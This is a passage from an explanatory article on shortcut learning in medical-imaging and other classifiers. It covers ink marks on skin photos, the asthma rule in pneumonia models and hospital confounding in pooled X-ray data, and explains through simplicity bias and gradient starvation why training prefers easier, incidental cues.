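More than half of the harmless moles became false positives when there was ink beside them. The lesions were the same, so it is hard to attribute this to anything but the ink, and maps of which parts of the pictures influenced the network also highlighted it. The AUC fell much less than the number of false positives rose, because AUC depends only on how the system ranks the cases, and ink on every picture raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking could suffer more, because an inked mole might score higher than a melanoma without ink. The network also did better on cropped pictures than on pictures without ink, so something else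 around the lesions may have misled it too.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training images may have contained more ink around melanomas than around moles. This is plausible, but they tested the trained network and did not examine its training data.

Gwern objects that this may not be a fault. If doctors in ordinary practice put ink around the lesions that concern them, then ink carries real information, and a system that uses it may make better diagnoses. The experiment marked harmless moles as well, which broke the link between ink and concern, so it could not measure performance in ordinary use. Gwern suggests a field trial in several hospitals that follows each case until the diagnosis is certain. Gwern also asks whether dermatologists will ever stop measuring worrying lesions with rulers.

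The objection about what the experiment can show is valid, because ink is informative wherever doctors apply it selectively. But relying on the ink does harm when, for example, marking practices change. A clinic that marks every lesion before removing it would get many false alarms. Someone photographing a mole at home has no ink to add, so a melanoma might get too low a score.

The other situation can arise even if marking habits never change. A doctor usually consults such a system for a second opinion, and a system that scores very well on average could still be useless for that purpose. Suppose a dermatologist has examined a mole, put the odds of melanoma at 1 to 4 and marked it in ink. If ink is four times as common around melanomas as around harmless moles, the system may quadruple its own odds because of the mark. A dermatologist who takes that increase as fresh evidence will move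 from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, or from 20% to 50%, although the increase reflects only the dermatologist's own suspicion.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

Doctors also act on their suspicions, and their actions can change the outcome a model is supposed to predict. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

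Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Asthma thus made pneumonia more dangerous but also brought patients better care. That care is a step between asthma and survival, not a confounder, because it does not influence whether a patient has asthma.

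Invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 20 in every 100 asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home, but only 6 in intensive care, and that 11 in every 100 other patients die. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records went to intensive care, a model will learn a risk of about 6% for them. That figure will also be right for a test set from the same hospitals. But the hospital needs to know the risk at home, which is 20%. If it sends asthmatics home because the model rates them at 6%, they lose the care that kept their risk low, and this distribution shift makes the model's prediction wrong.

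Unlike the bubbles, asthma is a feature the designers wanted the model to use, but the model learned its effect in the wrong direction. If they deleted asthma from the inputs, the model would predict roughly average risk for asthmatics, which in the invented figures is still about half of what it should be.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They could have repaired the networks for asthma too, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They gave the hypothetical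 example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found support for this worry when they analysed the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. They used a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features, so a person can inspect every part. The model again gave asthmatics a lower risk, as it did patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits the model. The abstract of a talk about this work, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list.

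The records also contained an incidental cue, like the ink on the skin photographs. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who had no blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney damage and other serious problems. Doctors probably did not order the test for people who looked well, so a missing result reflected the doctor's impression of the patient. If a hospital began testing everyone, the cue would disappear even though its patients' health had not changed.

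### Keeping only some of the cases

Selection can link two features even when neither causes the other and they share no common cause. Suppose a photographer takes 1,000 pictures of animals. One in five shows a rare species, and three in ten have good light, regardless of the species. An editor keeps every picture that has a rare species, good light or both, and throws out the rest.

| Picture | Taken | Kept |
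|---|---|---|
| Rare animal, good light | 60 | 60 |
| Rare animal, dull light | 140 | 140 |
| Common animal, good light | 240 | 240 |
| Common animal, dull light | 560 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 440 |

Of the pictures taken, 20% show a rare animal, in both good and dull light. Of the pictures kept, 20% of those in good light show a rare animal, but 100% of those in dull light do, because the editor kept no dull pictures of common animals. A classifier trained on the editor's collection could therefore answer "rare" for dull light and "common" for good light, and be right for 380 of the 440 pictures, or 86%. On the photographer's full set of 1,000 pictures, it would get only those same 380 right, or 38%, while a rule that always answered "common" would get 80%.

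The arrows here run the opposite way from those of a confounder:

rare animal → picture kept ← good light

Statisticians call a shared effect like this a collider. Looking only at cases where the collider has a particular value, in this case the pictures the editor kept, can create an association between its causes. This can happen even if the selection isn't strict. If the editor had also kept one in ten of the dull pictures of common animals, 140 of the 196 dull pictures in the collection (71%, instead of 100%) would show a rare animal.

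*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "selection bias" more broadly, for any departure from a random sample of the world, and attributes to it all associations that come from data collection. This includes cases where people photograph some combinations more often than others. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that its crabs very often appear on dinner plates rather than in their natural habitat.

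Selection can also weaken an association. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that learned to tell melanomas that had grown deeper into the skin from those that had not. The researchers left pictures with surgical ink in their data. They considered the ink less of a problem than in the earlier work on moles because every lesion in their collection had needed removal and none was benign, so ink could not separate harmless lesions from dangerous ones. They still noted a theoretical risk that doctors had marked the thicker melanomas more often.

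## What happens when data from several sources are pooled

A single hospital rarely has enough X-rays of one disease to train a large network, so developers often combine collections from several hospitals. Pooling gives the network more varied examples, which should make it depend less on the peculiarities of any one hospital. But it can create a spurious association that no single collection contained.

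This happens when the sources differ both in how their data look and in how common the condition is:

appearance of the image ← hospital → share of patients with the disease

The hospital is a confounder here because both the look of the images and the frequency of the disease differ between hospitals, so anything in an image that indicates its origin also predicts the diagnosis. If the images looked alike, a network could not tell the hospitals apart, and if the disease were equally common everywhere, recognising the hospital would not help to predict it.

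### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured this effect using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018).

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
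| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, so this broad criterion accounts for some of the 34.2% positive rate.

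Zech and colleagues trained one convolutional network on the NIH images, another on the Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They kept each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Training data | Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
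|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score therefore suggested a large improvement that a hospital buying the system would not have seen. At a threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test but only 23% of those in Indiana.

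The network trained on pooled data got the best score of the three in Indiana, so pooling did not make it worse there. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The experiment shows most clearly that the pooled test overstated the network's ability.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side were a strong cue, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Possible reasons the source is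 so widely detectable include differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Even data from one hospital can be pooled data in this sense. Another network correctly identified the department for all of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

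### The score of a rule based only on the hospital

A rule that ignores the lungs can do well on the pooled test. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Let a be the share of all positive cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all negative cases that do. To find the AUC, draw one positive and one negative case at random.

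- With probability a(1 − b), the positive case is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- With probability (1 − a)b, it is the other way round, and the rule ranks them wrongly.
- With probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), both come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half.

Adding the correct pairs to half the ties gives

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

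In the full collections, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positive images (14,515 of 15,868) and 20.1% of the negative ones (27,881 of 138,648). A rule that scores each image only by whether it came from Mount Sinai would therefore have an AUC of about 0.857. Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for such a rule on their test set, where the proportions were slightly different. Both figures are higher than the AUC any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

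The same division into pairs explains why the pooled score exceeds both within-hospital scores. Only about 25% of the pairs come from one hospital, 18% from Mount Sinai and 7% from NIH. In 73% of pairs, the positive case is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, and in the remaining 2% it is the reverse. Suppose a network always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images, and within each hospital performs as the jointly trained network did. Its pooled AUC would be

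0.731 × 1 + 0.017 × 0 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This is almost exactly the reported 0.931. The network could have reached its score on the pooled data by reading the lungs with mediocre accuracy and recognizing the hospital almost perfectly.

Recognising the hospital may not explain all of the increase. The network trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the pooled images (0.862) than on images from either hospital alone, though it had no NIH images from which to learn that the hospital mattered. By the same calculation, it correctly ranked about 89% of the pairs with one image from each hospital, compared with 98% for the jointly trained network. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so some of those pairs may have been easy to rank for medical reasons.

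### Varying the prevalence at each hospital

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the proportion at each hospital varied between sets. They trained a new network on each set. The third column below applies the formula to these proportions, and the last two columns give the networks' measured AUCs.

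| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network on both hospitals | Network in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and NIH, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. When pneumonia was more common at one hospital than the other, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, especially because it also appeared when the researchers made pneumonia more common at NIH. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain the rise in that case. In the original data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, which falls between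 the ninefold and 99-fold differences tested in the experiment.

The evidence that imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, again because there were only 39 cases. The confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) and the lowest-scoring network (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. Still, all four unbalanced networks scored lower than the balanced one. A plausible reason is that Indiana's images vary in how closely they resemble those of one hospital or the other, so a network that has learned to use the resemblance adds a meaningless amount to each patient's score.

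### COVID-19 and one source for each answer

Few COVID-19 X-rays were available early in the pandemic, so many researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In the formula, a is then 1 and b is 0, so a rule based only on the source has an AUC of 1. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding, because every systematic difference between the sources predicts whether an image is positive.

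They reproduced the approach by combining 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 images from an online repository, which had gathered its COVID-19 cases from scientific articles and websites. They also built a second dataset from two Spanish collections, one of COVID-19 cases and one of other patients. Both collections came from the same region and a shared research team, so they expected fewer differences between positive and negative images. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

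| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online repository | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the first networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing when the sources changed, and the second networks lost about 60%. The Spanish dataset was no safer, because its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

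Simpler models showed the same kind of loss, so the size of the network was not the cause. The online repository probably favoured patients with visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels depended on laboratory tests. This mismatch did not explain the gap either, because the gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

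Editing the images revealed one of the cues the network used. The side markers looked different in the positive and negative sources, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This was only one pair of images, but the change has no obvious medical explanation.

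Some cues may also work at a new hospital, so even the 0.76 may overstate what the networks learned about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. They also found that, in images from new sources, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19.

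That conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed, and the direction of the X-rays is a doubtful example. Front-to-back images made up 26% of the online repository and 40% of the NIH images, but 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 collection and 5% of the other Spanish one. The association therefore ran in opposite directions in the two datasets, so a network that relied on it in one would have done worse on the other.

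A model can do worse than guessing when a cue that indicated one class in training indicates the other in new data. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonia from NIH. It had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere, where guessing would give 0.50. When both classes came from the same Spanish region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. They had cropped the images to the lungs to remove letters and arrows near the edges, but other differences between the sources evidently remained. They also point out that many published studies compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was over 40, with children aged one to five. A network could separate those groups by rib cage size.

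Combining institutions does not always produce such differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals, two of which drew on several institutions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases. This prevents the institution alone from revealing the label, but it was not enough in Zech and colleagues' study, where every hospital contributed both kinds of case in different proportions.

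These systems probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the group works, that clinical use was likely rare or nonexistent because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason.

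### Beer, beans and knees

COVID-19 could reasonably be expected to show up in the lungs, but Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose traits that should not be visible in an X-ray. They trained small convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

The knee X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. If eating habits differ between the clinics' locations, the clinic predicts diet in the same way that the hospital predicted pneumonia.

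The differences between sites need not be extreme to produce such scores. By the formula, a rule that only separated one group of clinics from the rest would reach 0.63 if that group supplied 60% of the people who avoided beans and 34% of those who ate them. For beer, the two shares would have to differ by 46 percentage points, which seems a lot for location alone to explain. Other characteristics that a knee X-ray might reveal, such as sex or age, could have contributed. Hill and colleagues attribute the results to several confounding and hidden variables, not to the clinic alone.

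They also found that they could not remove the cues simply by processing the images beforehand. When they blocked one cue, the networks learned another that the networks had not used before. This fits Zech and colleagues' finding that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

Hill and colleagues conclude that researchers need stronger evidence before claiming that images contain previously unknown medical information. An AUC of 0.73 for predicting beer drinking raises suspicion because the claim is absurd, but the same score for predicting the early signs of a disease might have been accepted as a discovery.

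### Chest X-ray models in 2026

Pooling can also turn one medical finding into a cue for another. In Zech and colleagues' data, 16.9% of the Mount Sinai images showed oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, compared with about 2% of those from NIH. Even if oedema and pneumonia were unrelated within each hospital, 26% of the pooled images with oedema would show pneumonia, against 9% of those without, because most of the images with oedema came from Mount Sinai. A network trained to report many findings at once could learn that any sign of illness makes every other illness more likely.

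Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, found something like this in four publicly available models, two of which were foundation models (large models meant to be adapted to many tasks). RoentMod is an image-editing program that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. The researchers used it to add one of six findings to each X-ray in a set with no recorded abnormality, then compared the models' predictions before and after.

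In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. The foundation model ElixrB was especially sensitive. When the researchers added a different finding, its predictions for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points, ranked among the model's predictions. The other foundation model, Ark+, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 points.

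The remaining two models came from the same software library. One was trained on several collections and the other only on NIH, and the NIH model showed less of the effect. This would be expected if pooling had strengthened the links between findings, but Cooke and colleagues did not test that explanation or whether the models recognised the hospital. Findings can also occur together for medical reasons, and training one model on many tasks may itself lead it to use the same features for all of them.

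Some of the changes in prediction may have been correct. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they found an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images for each of the other findings, although the program had not been asked to add one. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was not necessarily wrong. The enlarged hearts do not explain why adding oedema should change the prediction for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the editing program might also leave traces that people cannot see but a model can respond to.

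They then trained a new model on NIH images together with edited ones. On NIH test images, its AUC was 0.746 for pneumonia and 0.901 for oedema, compared with 0.678 and 0.766 for the library's NIH model. The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, the AUC for pneumonia rose from 0.664 to 0.675. The edited images also introduced a new association. Because each had exactly one added finding, the new model tended to underestimate the chance of one finding when another was present.

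Ark+ did much better on PadChest, with an AUC of 0.877 for pneumonia, despite its sensitivity to unrelated findings. A model can evidently have shortcuts and still be the most accurate one available. But Cooke and colleagues describe Ark+ as trained on all the collections, so PadChest may not have been an outside test for it the way Indiana was for Zech and colleagues' networks. As developers pool more of the public collections, fewer are left for such a test. Any shortcuts they miss can also spread, because a shortcut in a pretrained medical model can pass to many of the systems that others build on it (*SHORTKIT-ML*, 2026).

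## Why training settles on the easier cue

In the COVID-19 collections where each answer's examples came from a separate source, a rule that identified the source would have fitted the labels as well as one that identified the disease, so the data gave no basis for choosing between them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Either would bring the training loss to zero, but only learning chess would help the network in a game without arrows.

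Something other than the data must then determine which cue the model learns. Much of the explanation is the training procedure, which is nearly always a form of gradient descent. At each step, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

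### Two cues worked by hand

Take a classifier for cows and camels with only two inputs. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The incidental cue, the ground, has the value 3y, and the intended cue, the animal's shape, has the value y. Every cow in the training data is therefore the pair (3, 1) and every camel the pair (−3, −1). Either cue alone would be enough to get every answer right. The classifier computes

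score = w₁ × ground + w₂ × shape

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive for a right answer and grows with the classifier's confidence. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Both weights start at zero. With a step size of η, each step of gradient descent changes them by

change in w₁ = η × 3 × 1/(1 + eᵐ)

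change in w₂ = η × 1 × 1/(1 + eᵐ)

The last factor is the same in both lines, so w₁ is always three times w₂. A cue's contribution to the margin is its weight times its strength, so the ground contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ and the shape contributes w₂. Strength counts twice because the stronger cue gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input. For a camel on grass, the inputs are (3, −1) and the score is 9w₂ − w₂ = 8w₂, which is positive, so the classifier labels it "cow". It misclassifies every example with the ground reversed, however long the training lasts.

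The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) also explains why the shape never catches up. It measures how badly the classifier still fits the examples, and it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where each step is about 75 times smaller than the first. Nine-tenths of that margin comes from the ground, so although the classifier still learns the shape, the ground removes most of the error that would have driven that learning. With η = 0.01, reaching a margin of 5 takes about 1,500 steps, and w₂ is then 0.5. If the ground had been missing from the data, the same number of steps would have brought w₂ to about 2.6.

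Few real associations are perfect. If the ground agrees with the animal in a share α of the examples, the minority examples pull w₁ the other way, and after the first step the ground's contribution is 9(2α − 1) times the animal's. That is 8.1 times when α is 95%, and the ground's contribution is larger whenever α is above 5/9. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a more general result of the same form for a linear approximation of neural networks. If the strength of the incidental cue times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended cue, then for an initial period the expected loss is higher than that of a fifty-fifty guess on minority examples and lower on majority examples.

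Researchers observed the same order of learning in a 50-layer convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. Every few rounds of training, they showed the network pictures of landbirds on land, then the same birds without the backgrounds and the backgrounds without the birds. The network's outputs settled much sooner for the backgrounds alone than for the birds alone.

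### Simplicity bias

The strength of a cue is easy to define when the cues are two numbers, but not when they are grass and cows, which differ mainly in how complicated a rule each requires. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works for every animal except polar bears. A rule based on shape works for polar bears too, but it is harder to express. Training tends to find simple rules. This is known as simplicity bias, and researchers had mostly welcomed it as a reason large networks do not overfit more than they do.

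To test how strong the bias is, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. If all positive examples have high values of a cue and all negative examples have low values, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands from low to high, the boundary needs four pieces.

Researchers generated examples with one simple cue and 49 complex, five-band cues, each sufficient to determine the label. After training several types of network, they shuffled the values of some cues among the test examples to break their link with the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the simple cue was shuffled. When all 49 complex cues were shuffled instead, the networks gave the same answers, with no visible change in confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex cues and one simple cue. The networks could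 learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the researchers removed the simple cue.

The result also held for pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and replacing the vehicle had no effect. When one of the four was trained on the vehicles without the digits, it got 95.4% right.

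The bias towards the simple cue seems to matter even when the complex cues are more accurate. In a further experiment, the simple cue could give the right answer at most 95% of the time, while each of the complex cues, now with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied entirely on the simple cue and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. They scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the cases that the simple cue did not settle.

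This is strong evidence about artificial data in which the researchers built the cues to be separate and to differ sharply in simplicity. They present the extension to real data as a conjecture, and it depends on incidental cues being simple. Brightness and surgical ink plausibly are, but it is less clear that whatever identifies a hospital in most regions of an X-ray is. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, raises another doubt. It reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then correlations between inputs, and only later more intricate patterns. But it points out that networks may actually favor patterns that occur often, and that these may happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

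The bias is not a fixed property of networks either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles and found networks that do respond to the vehicle, which ordinary training had not found. Its method uses the most important directions in which a network changes during training. The choice of optimiser, the formula that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different cues at more even rates, on digits with an added pixel that revealed the answer in training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was the dominant cue and SGD concentrated on it. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both cues, while SGD concentrated on the pixel.

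The amount of data may matter as well. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest message that would let someone reconstruct the labels. Its length is

bits to describe the rule + bits to correct the rule's mistakes

Suppose a rule based on the ground takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong for 5% of the pictures, while a rule based on shape takes 10,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the ground rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the message containing the rule and its corrections is shorter with the ground rule up to about 35,000 pictures, and shorter with the shape rule beyond that. If the ground rule were never wrong, its message would be shorter for any number of pictures.

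This qualifies the point that more data from the same source will not remove a shortcut. More data can help if they include minority examples, but Kasetty and colleagues identify cases where more data do harm by making a complex, unreliable cue worth learning. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. The theory seems to conflict with the behavior of the networks that kept using a 95% reliable cue when perfect ones were available. Those networks may have had too few examples to reach the point of switching, or gradient descent may compress poorly in that case, but neither group's results settle the question.

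### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in the hand calculation is called "gradient starvation". *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones. Once the network classifies an example correctly by the frequent cue, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little from it about the rarer cue.

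*Gradient Starvation* extends the idea from frequency to strength and proves a version of it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two cues, with s₁ the larger, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. The theorem is that

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

so making the strong cue stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to the other cue, even though nothing about the other cue has changed. The proof covers two classes and two cues whose learning interacts slightly. It also assumes a network so wide that its weights hardly move in training, which makes its output approximately linear in the weights.

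An experiment in the same work shows that a small change in the data can lead a network to rely on the easier cue. The data were points on a plane, in two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. In one version, the crescents overlapped just enough that no straight line could separate them, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed both. In the other version, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between the classes. The network then used only the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard measures against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

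The paper's coloured-digit experiment is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour was the more reliable cue in the training data and even an ideal learner with no simplicity bias would have relied on it. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so a rule based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but for only 10% of the test data. An ordinary network got 91.1% right in training and 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey digits got 73.0% on the test.

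Blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, are a fairer test, because hair colour is visible in the picture and should be enough to classify them. They made up 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary network trained to sort portraits into blond and dark hair was right for 94.6% of the test pictures overall but only 40.4% in its worst group, the blond men. A network trained with an added penalty on large outputs, which in theory reduces starvation, reached 83.2% in its worst group. The photographs therefore contained usable information that ordinary training had not learned. On the coloured digits, both networks learned colour, but the penalised one also learned shape. *Gradient Starvation* concludes that the fault is failing to learn the harder cue, rather than learning the easier one.

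Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strong cue still predicts the right answer after training, ignoring weaker cues protects the network against overfitting to them.

### Why a few counterexamples are not enough

The result of the hand calculation changes if the training data include even one camel on grass and one cow on sand, because no rule based on the ground alone can then fit every example. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the classes. With the four points (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), that rule uses only the shape. This holds even if camels on grass and cows on sand make up one example in a million, because the width of the gap depends on where the points lie, not on how many there are.

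In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why networks rely on the background in many real tasks where the shape of the object determines the answer and the training data include some examples from the minority groups. They studied only tasks that ought to be easy, in which the intended cue is always right and a linear rule can use it. They found two mechanisms that make training rely on the incidental cue even in these tasks.

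One is that training stops before the incidental cue's contribution becomes negligible. They call this statistical skew because it comes from the unequal numbers of majority and minority examples. The first step of gradient descent raises the weight on the incidental cue in proportion to 2α − 1, as in the calculation above, and later steps are too small to undo this quickly. The ratio of the incidental cue's contribution to the intended cue's shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly the larger the majority. When 95% of the animals stand on the expected ground, the shape's contribution exceeds the ground's within a few thousand of the steps used earlier, and the classifier then gets the minority examples right. But reducing the ground's contribution from a fifth of the shape's to a tenth takes about 1,600 times as much training. The remaining contribution can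 still cause errors if the cue is stronger when the classifier is used than it was in training.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new distinct data points, so the max-margin rule stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still made more errors when the researchers altered the cue at test time, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

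Geometric skew, their other mechanism, does not depend on stopping early. It arises because real cows vary. The max-margin rule is also the rule with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights grow with the number of examples, presumably because a larger sample contains more unusual cases. A rule that uses only shape needs weights large enough for every picture, while a rule that uses the ground for the majority needs shape weights large enough only for the much smaller minority. The second rule has smaller weights overall, so gradient descent tends towards it.

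They proved bounds on the outcome. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the incidental cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin rule satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

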